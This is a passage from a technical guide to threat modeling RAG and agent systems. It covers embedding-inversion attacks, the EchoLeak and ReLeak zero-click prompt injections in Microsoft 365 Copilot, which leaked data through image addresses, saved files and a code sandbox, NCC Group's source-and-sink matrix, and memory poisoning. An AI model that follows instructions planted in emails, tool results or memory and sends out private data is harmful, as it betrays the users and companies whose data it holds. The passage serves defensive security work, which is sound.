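| Query 2 | Gateway | Embedding model | The question |
| Query 3 | Embedding model | Vector store | The question's embedding |
| Query 4 | Vector store | Reranker | Passages closest in meaning |
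| Query 5 | Reranker | Application code | The most relevant passages |
| Query 6 | Application code | LLM | A prompt built from the question and passages |
| Query 7 | LLM | Application code | The answer |
| Query 8 | Application code | User | The answer, after a guard has checked it |

The level 1 table for the kettle shop broke Hernan and colleagues' rule that every data store needs both a writer and a reader. The assistant read a passage on descaling from the vector store, but no flow had put the passage there. A team that diagrams only the chat will tend to make this mistake, because ingestion may have happened months earlier. It will then never ask who could have written the passage.

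Email is one of the sources in Enterprise RAG, so if the system ingests staff mailboxes, someone outside the company can add content to the vector store by emailing an employee, without having an account.

Permissions can also get lost between the two paths. *Deploying Scalable Enterprise RAG on Kubernetes with Ansible Automation*, by the Intel engineers Prostko and Raulin, explains that the vector database does not record who could read the original files. A payroll file that only three people could open might therefore become a set of passages that the assistant would quote to anyone. Prostko and Raulin describe a fix in version 1.3.0. Before each search, the software checks the file storage to see which buckets (top-level folders) the user may read, and searches only data from those. The check works bucket by bucket, so a company would have to keep files with different readers in different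 buckets.

The store needs different defences against people who can read it, write to it or only contribute to it. Someone with read access can copy its contents without visibly disrupting anything. Someone with write access can replace or delete the real expenses policy. Someone who can only contribute can't change existing entries, but can add a new passage about expenses. Because the search returns whatever is closest in meaning to the question, that passage may reach the model alongside the real policy or instead of it. A check that existing entries haven't changed would detect a replacement or deletion, but not an added passage.

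A complete inventory row for the store might look like this. The owner, the backups and some of the harms are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | Vector store: embeddings, passages and links to the source files |
| Owner | Head of the document-search team |
| Location | Database in the data-processing zone; nightly backups on another server |
| Who can read it | Retrieval code, database administrators, anyone with a backup; users see some passages in answers |
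| Who can change it | Ingestion code, database administrators |
| Who can only add to it | Anyone who can get a document into a source, including outsiders who email staff |
| Harm if someone reads it | Private documents leak, whatever permissions the originals had |
| Harm if someone changes it | Staff get false answers that appear to come from company documents |
| Harm if someone adds to it | A planted passage reaches the model and may steer its answer |
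| Harm if it is unavailable | The assistant stops, or answers without the company's documents |
| Assumption about outside parts | The embedding model comes from an established publisher, and nobody altered it on the way |

The kettle shop's inventory had separate columns for who can read an asset and who can change it. A vector store needs a third column for who can add to it, because those people are usually the most numerous and the least trusted.

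### Whether embeddings need the same protection as text

Some vector stores, such as the one in a deployment guide from Intel, also hold the text the embeddings were made from, so a thief who copies the store can read it. The risk is harder to judge when a store holds only embeddings. Some companies keep the text themselves and send only embeddings to an outside search service, and embeddings also end up in caches and in traffic between programs. An embedding is a list of several hundred or more numbers, and it is not necessarily anonymous just because a person can't read it.

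Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this is unsafe. They assumed that an attacker has a stolen embedding and can send text to the model that produced it. If φ(x) is the embedding of a text x, and e is the stolen embedding, the attacker looks for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

This is the text whose embedding is closest in direction to the stolen one. There are too many possible texts to try them all, so Morris and colleagues trained one model to make a first guess and another to improve it. The second model receives the current guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and it produces a better guess. The attack repeats this step up to 50 times.

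An attack that reconstructs text from its embedding was first tested on 32-token passages, about 24 English words each, using an openly available embedding model. The first guess was never exactly right, but after 50 corrections the attack had recovered 41% of passages exactly. Keeping several candidate texts at each step raised this to 92%. With an OpenAI model, the attack recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens exactly, but only 8% of those averaging 81 tokens, although it still got most of the words. It also recovered 89% of full names in clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, where other researchers had inserted fake names. Training the attack requires millions of example texts and their embeddings, but at 2023 prices OpenAI would embed five million short documents for $35.

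Later attacks need less preparation. *ALGEN* (2025) works with a small number of leaked samples instead of millions. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that recovers the main content of texts without training a new attack for each embedding model. Both attacks still send queries to the model that made the embeddings, so a company might hope that keeping the model private will protect it.

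Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested an attacker who has only a dump of embeddings. The attacker doesn't know which model produced them and can't query it, but knows that the originals were English text and has some other embedding model to work with. Two embedding models give the same sentence completely different numbers, but both place sentences with similar meanings close together, so the overall arrangement is similar. Jha and colleagues trained a translator from one model's embeddings to the other's without any pairs of embeddings of the same text. Its output had to resemble the known model's embeddings, preserve the distances between texts, and yield the original embeddings when translated back.

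Once the embeddings are in the known model's format, existing inversion methods work on them. In a test on 50 Enron emails, the attack extracted information from as many as 80%, depending on the pair of models. Another LLM judged whether each reconstruction revealed anything from the original, which is a much looser measure than exact recovery. For example, a message saying that an expense report was ready for approval was reconstructed as a garbled mention of an upcoming expense statement. The reconstructions also revealed names, dates and lunch orders.

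The translator's accuracy depends on the size of the dump. For one pair of models, it ranked the correct text first among 8,192 candidates 92% of the time after training on a million embeddings from the unknown model. Accuracy fell to 81% with 50,000 embeddings and 1% with 10,000. A large company's document store could easily exceed 50,000 passages, but a kettle shop's manuals probably wouldn't.

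Keeping the name of the embedding model secret may not help much either. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) shows how to identify which of 13 models a search system uses by looking only at which documents it returns. Of 7,433 ordinary questions, 1,249 produced results that distinguished all 13. Dropping weak search results cut that number to 194, but the same cut-off made search almost useless with one of the models. The attacker needs a copy of the document collection to compare results against, so the method works better against a service built on public documents than against a company's private files.

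Newer commercial embedding models are vulnerable too. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted the 2023 attack to models from OpenAI and Mistral and ran it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 texts in each of five categories. They allowed at most five corrections and kept only one candidate at a time, so this was a cheaper attack than the one that reached 92%. Ignoring capital letters and stray spaces, the results for two of the categories were:

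| Embedding model | Health-related instructions recovered exactly | General instructions recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Health questions often have the same form, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, which may make them easier to guess. Short pieces of code were the hardest to recover. The health questions were requests to a chatbot, not medical records. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once and report no margins of error, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the finding that all three leak.

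The main reason for caution about these results is the length of the text. AnythingLLM, the document-chat program that Raelijohn and colleagues used, has a default passage size of 1,000. Even if that counts characters, it is more than ten times the length of the texts that Elaasar and Lopes recovered, and exact recovery was already rare at 81 tokens. Users' questions are shorter, often about 60 to 80 characters, so their embeddings may reveal more than those of the documents. A question could also be more sensitive than any passage it retrieves, for example if an employee asks about a medical condition. If the system caches or logs query embeddings, its inventory needs another row for them.

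Some systems store many embeddings for each scanned page instead of one, which exposes page images in another way. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) shows how to use such an index alone to work out which of 13 public models made it, put shuffled embeddings back in order and redraw the page. The attack doesn't work on an index that merges the embeddings, and the tests covered a single family of models. The paper also points out that someone who already has a document can check whether the index contains it by embedding it and looking for a match. A match would show, for instance, that a company holds a leaked contract.

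One possible defence is to add random noise to the embeddings. Morris and colleagues found that a little noise made search only about 2% worse while cutting their score for reconstructed text to 13% of its original value, and they suggested it as a defence against simple attacks. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attacker who has seen only noisy embeddings and trains a program to remove the noise before reconstructing the text, so noise alone no longer looks sufficient. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes another defence, which multiplies every embedding by a secret factor. If that factor is a single positive number and the embeddings originally all had the same length, as is common, an attacker can undo the multiplication by scaling them back.

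The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker needs besides the stolen embeddings.

| Attack | What else the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Queries to the embedding model; millions of texts for training | Exact short texts; many of the words in longer ones |
| *ALGEN* | Queries to the embedding model; a few leaked samples | Reconstructed text |
| Zhang and colleagues | Queries to the embedding model | Main content |
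| Jha and colleagues | Tens of thousands of embeddings from the same store; any other embedding model | Topics, names, fragments |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Queries to the commercial model; millions of texts for training | Up to 47% of short texts exactly |
| *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* | Copies of public embedding models | Redrawn pages |

The safest rule is to protect embeddings as strictly as the most sensitive text that went into them. The rule also covers backups and copies on an outside company's servers, and it requires deleting a document's embeddings along with the document. An attacker may recover only fragments of a long passage, but a fragment can contain a name and a diagnosis, and the attacker can keep a stolen embedding and try better methods on it later.

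Inversion research also illustrates the best feature of the Intel method, which is that companies don't have to re-examine their own systems when a new attack appears. In Intel's terms, the 2023 attack requires an attacker to be able to inspect the embeddings and query the embedding model. A company with a private embedding model could reasonably have marked that attack out of scope, noting that the second requirement was missing. The 2025 attack drops that requirement. Once someone adds the new attack to the shared list, the match changes for every company whose embeddings an attacker could copy.

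### An illustration without a test

The Enterprise RAG case shows how to use the method but gives little evidence of how well it works. Intel researchers applied their own method to Intel's software. They don't report how many threats they found, how long it took or what they missed, and they didn't have another team analyse the same system with STRIDE. They call their method the first bottom-up approach to threat modeling for AI, although von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues had already published an asset-based method in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) and tried it with participants.

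The case also applies only part of the method. It mostly records "read" and "write" access instead of the finer degrees, and it describes jailbreaking as an "execute" capability, which isn't among the degrees the researchers define. It distinguishes writing from contributing in only a few places, including the vector database.

A second example is an imagined agent that writes Rust programs. An attacker publishes a malicious package with the same name as one of the company's private packages, and the agent downloads the malicious one. The researchers trace this through the project files, the agent's ability to build programs and the settings for private packages, and argue that traditional analysis would concentrate on where the code runs. The example connects these steps clearly, but attackers used this trick against human programmers before such agents existed, so a conventional review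 might well have found it.

The matching step, as published, also has a gap, because it checks whether each required capability appears somewhere in the team's records but not whether one attacker could have them all. For example, if a database administrator can read the vector store and an outsider can add documents to it, an attack that needs both capabilities would count as in scope even if the two never cooperate. The researchers do advise teams to consider different kinds of attacker separately, and a team could fix the problem by keeping separate records for each kind.

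Even then, the records don't show whether one capability leads to another. The outsider's email reaches an employee's answer only if the ingestion code reads that mailbox, the employee has permission to search the resulting bucket, and the passage ranks high enough to be retrieved for the question. A team would find those conditions by following the ingestion and query paths rather than by matching the lists.

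## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, showed that this kind of path worked in a commercial product. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. Aim Labs found that an outsider could email an employee and later receive private company data, even if the employee never opened the email or clicked on anything. It named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which published an advisory on 11 June 2025 under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711.

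### From an outsider's email to an outsider's server

Copilot is a RAG application. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the discoverers' own report, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, the company's internal sites and the history of Teams chats. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study based on published information, describe the same path as Ravia:

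1. An outsider emails an employee, and the message goes into the employee's mailbox.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. The search finds the outsider's email relevant and retrieves it, along with internal documents.
3. The application code puts the question, the email and the documents into one context window.
4. The model follows instructions in the email. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains private text from the context window.
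5. The employee's browser displays the answer. A browser has to request an image from its address before it can show it, so it sends out the address, including the private text. A Microsoft service passes the request on to the outsider's server, which records it.

The permission check that GTKlondike recommended for private data would not have helped, because Copilot retrieved only what the employee could already read, and the leak happened after retrieval.

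Ravia says the attack could leak anything in the context window, including the whole chat history, retrieved files, and details that Copilot loads in advance, such as the names of the user and the company. An inventory of mailboxes and document libraries could easily omit the context window because it lasts for only one call. During that call, however, it holds company documents alongside text from strangers. The context window needs its own row in the inventory and protection to match the most sensitive document that the search can retrieve.

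### The diagram before and after

A team adding a similar assistant to its own company might plausibly have drawn the following diagram. It is an illustration, not Microsoft's.

| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee | Application code | A question, after login |
| 2 | Application code | Search service | Search terms |
| 3 | Mailbox, files and chats | Search service | Matching text the employee may read |
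| 4 | Search service | Application code | Emails and documents |
| 5 | Application code | Model | The question with the retrieved text |
| 6 | Model | Application code | An answer |
| 7 | Application code | Employee | The answer |

The diagram looks like that of an internal tool. The employee is the only external entity, and nobody else seems to be involved except the company that runs the model. A reviewer would probably spend most of their time on flow 3, checking that employees can't search each other's mailboxes. EchoLeak used four flows that this diagram lacks.

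| Missing flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outside sender | Mailbox, through the mail server | An email |
| B | Application code | Employee's browser | The answer, including the addresses of any images |
| C | Browser | Microsoft service | A request containing an image's address |
| D | Microsoft service | Outsider's server | The same request, passed on |

Flow A shows that strangers can write to the mailbox. Nobody writes to the mailbox in the original diagram, so Hernan and colleagues' rule that every store needs a writer might have prompted the team to add Flow A. But the team could also have satisfied the rule by drawing an arrow from a colleague to the mailbox. Like the vector store in Enterprise RAG, the mailbox needs an inventory entry under "who can only add to it", which here would be "anyone with the employee's address".

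Outsiders can also introduce text through channels other than email. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists GeminiJack, a December 2025 attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise in which an outsider only had to share a document or send a calendar invitation. A company's calendar contains text written by outsiders, even though the company might think of it as internal data because only employees look at it.

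Flows B and C are missing because the original diagram treats the employee and the employee's browser as a single element. The kettle shop's level 1 diagram did the same by ending flow 14 at the customer. This is harmless if the answer is plain text, because the browser has nothing to fetch. But if the answer can include images, the browser is a process that sends its own requests, so displaying the answer can send data out of the company.

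Ordinary email has a milder version of this problem. When a mail program loads a remote picture in a newsletter, the sender can learn that somebody has opened the newsletter, which is why many mail programs block remote pictures. The sender wrote that picture's address in advance, so it can contain only what the sender already knew. Copilot's model wrote the address after receiving the company's documents, so the address could contain information from them.

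Reddy and Gujral advise companies to map data flows and to extend security reviews to "render surfaces", the places where an application displays a model's output. A team following this advice would draw each render surface as a separate process on the diagram and ask what it fetches, because a chat window, an email preview and a phone app may treat the same answer differently.

Microsoft already had controls at three points on the path EchoLeak used. A classifier checked text for injected instructions before it reached the model, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy limited where images could come from. All three failed, but they were in sensible places. Microsoft's engineers had evidently thought about text coming in from strangers and data going out through the display, so their failure to catch EchoLeak should not be blamed on a poor diagram.

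A fuller diagram might still have helped with flow D. If the arrow stops at a Microsoft service, the data seems to have stayed with a trusted party. The reviewer also has to know that the service requests URLs on behalf of others, and what it sends in those requests.

### The instruction in the email

Even with all the missing flows added, the diagram doesn't show that the model would treat the email as an instruction. Suppose an employee asks Copilot whether a supplier's quote, which arrived in an email from outside the company, fits a private project budget. Copilot has to put both the quote and the budget into the context window and use both in its answer, which might legitimately include a chart or a company logo. EchoLeak involves the same stores, processes and arrows, but the email, rather than the employee's question, determines what the model does with the private data.

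Ravia calls the second case an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that gets a more privileged program to fetch something for it. The comparison is a good one, but an operating system can check which program made a request. A model's output doesn't come with a record of which sentence in the context window caused it. (Run-time labels, as in CaMeL and FIDES, are an attempt to supply part of that record.)

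The official classification reflects the same idea. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, files EchoLeak under command injection, a category for flaws in which outside data runs as a command. In conventional software, a programmer can usually find and correct the line of code where this happens, but in Copilot it happened inside the model, which the diagram shows as a single circle.

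The diagram is more useful for showing where this behaviour would matter. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post with the same title as Ravia's report, Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. A system with all three is open to this kind of theft. A team can find all three on a complete DFD without knowing how the model works. It can then assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions in untrusted text, and look for a connection to remove.

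Testing is needed to find out whether the model follows such instructions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) calls leaks through displayed images well known and considers it crucial to test for them during threat modeling. In its test, an attack gets half marks if the planted link appears in the agent's output, which shows that the outgoing flow exists. It gets more if the agent has also filled in the user's details, which shows that private data will travel along that flow. In the framework's example, an agent that writes reports included the planted links.

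### The fix and the severity score

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim Labs found it. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the advisory, says that Microsoft has fully mitigated the flaw, that customers don't need to act, and that nobody had exploited it. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The advisory doesn't explain what Microsoft changed. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and some links from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in certain contexts.

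Customers couldn't have done much to prevent the attack. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped it. A customer's diagram could have shown what was at risk, but only Microsoft could change most of the elements on it.

Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). CVSS is a standard formula that rates severity from 0 to 10. Both agreed that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network without an account or any action by the user.

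Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the catalogue record, lists Microsoft's inputs to the formula. Besides a high loss of secrecy, Microsoft recorded a small loss of integrity and a change of "scope", which means that a flaw in one component harms something under a different security authority. This is roughly the same as damage crossing a trust boundary. Without the integrity loss and the scope change, the formula gives 7.5, which may be how the NVD reached its figure. If so, Microsoft and the NVD disagreed partly about where one system ends and another begins.

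"No user action" is a slight overstatement. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question, and the search had to retrieve the email in response. Reddy and Gujral list occasional use of Copilot among their assumptions. That is a safe assumption at a company that pays for it, but the attacker still had to wait for a question that would retrieve the email.

Reddy and Gujral also compare eight defences in a table. They judge that strict limits on outgoing requests, or approval by a person, would stop the theft, and that separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt would not. The table deserves little weight. They call it theoretical in the caption and say in the limitations section that they ran no experiments, yet they refer to "our tests" in the accompanying text. The table also conflicts with their statement that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used emails from unknown senders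 to answer questions about internal projects. That statement seems right, because the attack needs every step of the path, and keeping the email out of the context window breaks the path, as blocking the outgoing request does. Unlike blocking requests, however, keeping outside email away from internal questions would also prevent Copilot from comparing the supplier's quote with the budget.

### ReLeak and the new exits

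The same pattern still worked in Copilot in 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, described three more ways to take data from Copilot without a click. The research came from the team that had found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs after the security company Cato Networks bought Aim. The three attacks differed only in how the data left Copilot. In each, an outsider's email entered the mailbox, Copilot retrieved it while answering an ordinary question, and the model followed the instructions in it.

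| Attack | Where the private text went | What sent it out of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An image's address in the answer | The employee's browser, through a Microsoft service |
| ReLeak, images | An image's address in the answer | The employee's browser, through Microsoft's Bing |
| ReLeak, saved files | A link in a document that Copilot created | Microsoft's background processing of stored files |
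| ReLeak, code | Code that Copilot ran | Copilot's code interpreter |

The saved-file attack routes outgoing data through a data store. Copilot saved a document to the company's file storage, and a separate Microsoft process later read it and followed the link. In tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even if the employee never opened the document, according to *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site. A team that had learned from EchoLeak to draw the browser as a process would still have missed this exit if its diagram stopped at the file storage. The rule that every store needs a reader applies here too, and the reader may be a program that nobody thinks of as part of the assistant.

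The code attack exposes a different weakness in diagrams. Copilot can run short programs in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be isolated. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, so a careful team would have drawn no arrow from it to the internet. Cato's researchers nevertheless sent data out of it. A DFD based on documentation shows the flows that the designers intended, so somebody has to test for flows it omits as well as those it shows.

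Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) says that Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September, the saved-file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. The code flaw scored 8.6, which Antipov says was revised from 7.4. Antipov could not confirm public scores for the other two. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports no known thefts. Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made".

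That verdict seems fair for this path. Microsoft closed the individual exits, but Copilot still couldn't reliably distinguish an outsider's text from a legitimate instruction, and its new abilities to create files and run code gave the data more ways out. A team should therefore review its diagram whenever it adds an ability, even if the model and the data haven't changed. The image exit had a partial precedent in SearchLeak, an earlier attack that Antipov notes also sent data out through Bing. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes that attack, which the security company Varonis found and which needed one click.

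The known cases come from researchers, many of them at companies that sell protection against such attacks. Ravia's report, for example, recommends Aim's own product. Microsoft confirmed and fixed the flaws, but these cases don't show how often criminals use the same method. The lack of known victims is only modestly reassuring, because some of these leaks are hard for customers to notice. In ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes, an email caused ChatGPT's research agent to send out data from a user's Gmail inbox. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring might have recorded nothing.

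## NCC Group's source and sink matrix for agents with tools and memory

EchoLeak and the ReLeak attacks all began in an employee's mailbox but sent data out by different routes. A team can look for such pairs of entry point and exit route before an attacker does, by listing everything that supplies text to the model against everything that uses the model's output. David Brauchler, a technical director at NCC Group, developed this approach while testing clients' applications. It changes how a team reads a data-flow diagram, because how much the model should be trusted depends on the text in its latest input.

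### Replacing the model with an attacker

Brauchler set out the basic test in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, a February 2024 post signed nccdavid. The post's example is a simple architecture in which a server holds protected data that other programs can reach only through a backend interface. The frontend and a language model can both send requests to that interface. The frontend takes requests from users, limits what each user can see, and passes users' text to the model.

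Suppose a model compares financial records and so can read several customers' records at once. The frontend blocks a customer from requesting another customer's records, but the customer might still get them by influencing the model, because the model's access to the data bypasses the frontend's limits.

Brauchler finds such routes with a test called Models as Threat Actors (MATA). He replaces every model on the diagram with an attacker and checks which assets the attacker could then reach. In an August 2025 interview with CSO, a publication for security managers, Brauchler said a design is vulnerable if an attacker in the model's position could reach something normally out of reach.

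The kettle shop's order function passes this test. It adds the logged-in customer's account to every query, so an attacker in the model's place would get only that customer's orders. The team can see this without guessing what wording might fool the model.

The test also covers models used as defences. A filter that is itself a model receives the attacker's text too, so the team has to replace it with an attacker as well. Intel's researchers recommended strengthening the guard in Enterprise RAG. By Brauchler's reasoning, a stronger guard is useful extra protection, but the team should first reduce what the LLM behind it can reach.

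A system can keep using a model that its designers treat as an attacker. Brauchler gives the example of a factory where a model stops production when it detects danger to life. An attacker in the model's place could do harm by never stopping production. The remedy is ordinary code that checks for conditions known to be dangerous and stops production whatever the model's output.

Applied strictly, the test treats a model as hostile even if no outsider's text ever reaches it. The slides for Brauchler's August 2025 Black Hat talk, *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, give a more precise version, which replaces a model with an attacker only when the model receives untrusted data. A team using this version has to know which model calls include untrusted data.

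### Trust that changes from call to call

In *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, the sequel to the 2024 post, NCC Group argues that in each call, an application should trust a model only as much as it trusts whoever wrote the least trusted text in the input. A logged-in customer, by contrast, keeps the same level of trust until they log out. If the input combines the developer's instructions, a customer's question and some public reviews, the shop should trust the output no more than it trusts an anonymous reviewer.

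This is awkward for a DFD, where each process has a fixed place on one side of a trust boundary. The shop's model might answer a question about an order and, a minute later, summarise reviews. The diagram shows the same circle for both tasks, but strangers can influence only the summary. In the podcast episode *Your AI is not as secure as you think it is*, Brauchler told South that developers are used to setting a component's permissions at the start and leaving them alone. A model's trustworthiness, however, changes at "prompt time", when the application code assembles its input.

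One way to write the rule uses sets of permissions. Let P(w) be the functions that a writer w may use on the current customer's account. If the context window contains text from writers w₁ to wₙ, the model should have access only to

$$A = P(w_1) \cap P(w_2) \cap \dots \cap P(w_n)$$

These are the functions that every writer may use. Ranking the writers by trust would not be enough, because two customers have the same rank but neither may spend the other's money.

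To apply the rule, a team has to know who wrote each piece of text, even after the text has passed through several stores and models. Brauchler calls this trust-flow tracking. If a model summarises a malicious review, the summary may contain the reviewer's instructions. Once the application saves the summary in the conversation history, any instructions in it go into every later call. NCC Group therefore advises developers to keep output like this summary permanently away from any model that can perform sensitive operations.

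Tracking text through a model is harder than tracking it through ordinary software. According to *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), conventional tools follow data by its exact address in the computer's memory, but models routinely paraphrase, summarise or translate what they receive. None of the reviewer's words may survive in a summary that the review has influenced. The cautious solution is to label all of a model's output with the trust level of its least trusted input. (CaMeL and FIDES enforce rules of this kind automatically.)

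A team can show the difference on an ordinary DFD by drawing the model twice. One circle represents calls that contain only text from the developer and the customer, and the other represents calls that include text from anyone else. Each circle then has a fixed set of permissions, even if both represent the same model on the same machine.

### A matrix for a weather assistant

In Brauchler's terms, a source is any system whose output goes into the model's context window, and a sink is any system that uses the model's output. The team looks for cases where an attacker could write to a source and, through the model, reach a sink that the attacker couldn't otherwise use.

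Brauchler's slides describe an assistant with functions for buying products, deleting the user's account, adding friends and checking the weather. When a user asks about the weather, the weather service returns a reply that says it is sunny and includes a request to buy the service's book 100 times. The reply goes into the context window, and the purchase function is available, so the assistant may buy the 100 books.

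The matrix below extends this example with product reviews and a memory. A dash means the writer is already allowed to use the sink.

| | Customer's message | Weather report | Product reviews | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can write to it** | The customer | The weather service | Any customer | Anyone whose text reaches the assistant |
| **Sink: reply on screen** | – | False or harmful answer | False or harmful answer | Biased answers in later conversations |
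| **Sink: purchase function** | – | Customer buys 100 books | Customer buys the reviewer's product | Unwanted purchase in a later conversation |
| **Sink: account deletion** | – | Customer loses the account | Customer loses the account | Customer loses the account later |
| **Sink: memory** | – | Planted note | Planted note | One false note leads to others |

The row of writers takes the most thought. The shop didn't choose the weather company to decide what customers buy, though a developer might consider its report safe because the shop chose the company. Once somebody connects the report to a model with a purchase function, the report needs more trust than it did for its original purpose.

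The application code can prevent the book order by disabling the purchase function once outside text arrives. Brauchler calls this dynamic capability shifting. The number of matrix cells it clears depends on how long the function stays unavailable.

| When the code withdraws the purchase function | Weather report to purchase | Reviews to purchase | Memory to purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Possible | Possible | Possible |
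| Only for the call that first includes the outside text | Possible one turn later | Possible one turn later | Possible in a later conversation |
| For the rest of the conversation | Blocked | Blocked | Possible in a later conversation |
| Also whenever memory contains a note saved after outside text arrived | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Withdrawing the function for a single call achieves little, because the application resends the conversation every time. When the customer says "thanks", the weather service's request goes to the model again. These measures also clear only the purchase row, so a weather report could still get the customer's account deleted unless the code withdraws the account-deletion function too.

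Brauchler's published matrix marks even text from the user's own profile as a danger when the sink is a function that changes the application's internal settings. An ordinary user presumably has no right to change those settings, so a model that can do it for them has too much power.

The podcast interview describes a case from NCC Group's work for a client. An administrator could ask an assistant questions in plain English, and the model turned them into database queries. The model could read the database but not change it, and only the administrator saw its replies. The client considered this safe. But outsiders could write some of the database entries, and the chat window displayed images, so a reply could carry data out much as in EchoLeak. NCC Group's testers planted text in one entry and extracted another they had no right to see. A matrix would have paired the outsiders' entries, as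 a source, with the chat window, as a sink, in one cell.

Brauchler told CSO that almost every AI system NCC Group had assessed was vulnerable to attack. According to a summary of Brauchler's (2025) talk, the team surveyed dozens of applications. This experience is useful, but it isn't a measured failure rate. NCC Group sells these assessments, and its clients may differ from companies that never order one. Brauchler also hasn't published a comparison of teams that use the matrix with teams that don't.

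### Memory as both source and sink

Memory is both a source and a sink in the matrix because the model's output goes into it and later comes back as input. A team therefore has to trace paths across cells as well as check each cell. Once the code withdraws the purchase function for the rest of the conversation, the weather service has no direct route to that function, but data from the service can still reach it through memory.

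Suppose the weather service plants a note on Monday that the customer likes to buy its books. On Thursday the customer starts a new conversation and asks for help choosing a present. The application code loads the note but finds no weather report or review in the conversation, so it makes the purchase function available. An accurate diagram of either conversation would show only part of the attack, because the weather service appears only in Monday's and the purchase only in Thursday's.

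Memory poisoning differs from the prompt injection described so far mainly in its delayed effect. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says that a prompt injection's effect typically disappears when the conversation ends. A planted memory may affect the assistant weeks later, in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker.

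*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, classifies attacks partly by where they persist. An injected prompt lasts for the session, a poisoned document stays in the search index, and a poisoned memory stays in the memory store. Persistence would be a useful addition to the matrix because, if two sources can reach the same sink, the one whose text lasts longer gives the attacker more chances and takes more work to clean up.

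Time can mislead a team even within one task. Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, compared two ways of measuring how far an action is from the outside text that came before it. The sequence distance, D_T, counts every step in between. The influence distance, D_I, is the length of the shortest path that can also use recorded links, such as the link between saving a note and reading it back. The difference is

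$$G = D_T - D_I$$

For example, an agent might receive outside text at step 5, save a note at step 6, read the note at step 24 and send an email at step 25. The sequence distance is 20, but the influence distance is 3 because the note links step 6 directly to step 24. A reviewer scrolling through the log would see a long gap between the outside text and the email, although the text was in effect back in the context window just before the email.

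Hossain and Haldar calculated both distances for 454 pairs of outside text and sensitive action, taken from 360 runs with four models. In 96.9% of the pairs, the action was closer by influence than by sequence. The median distance was 23 steps by sequence and 12 by influence. Half of the attacks in the test used saved notes by design, which must have raised the percentage. Under a stricter definition of a link, it was 91.0%, compared with 33.8% for a set of shorter banking tasks that had no notes. A larger gap did not reliably predict a successful attack. The study shows that the paths are common in long tasks with notes, but a team can't tell from a path alone whether the model will follow the instructions that arrive along it.

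Microsoft (2026) also reported attempts outside the laboratory. In February, it said that companies were trying to plant recommendations for themselves in the memories of people's AI assistants. They used web links, often behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", which opened the person's assistant with a prompt already filled in when clicked. The prompt asked the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

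Microsoft looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. (The post's introduction says "over 50" and counts 14 industries.) The companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Some websites probably needed little technical skill to add such buttons, since free tools for making them were advertised as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

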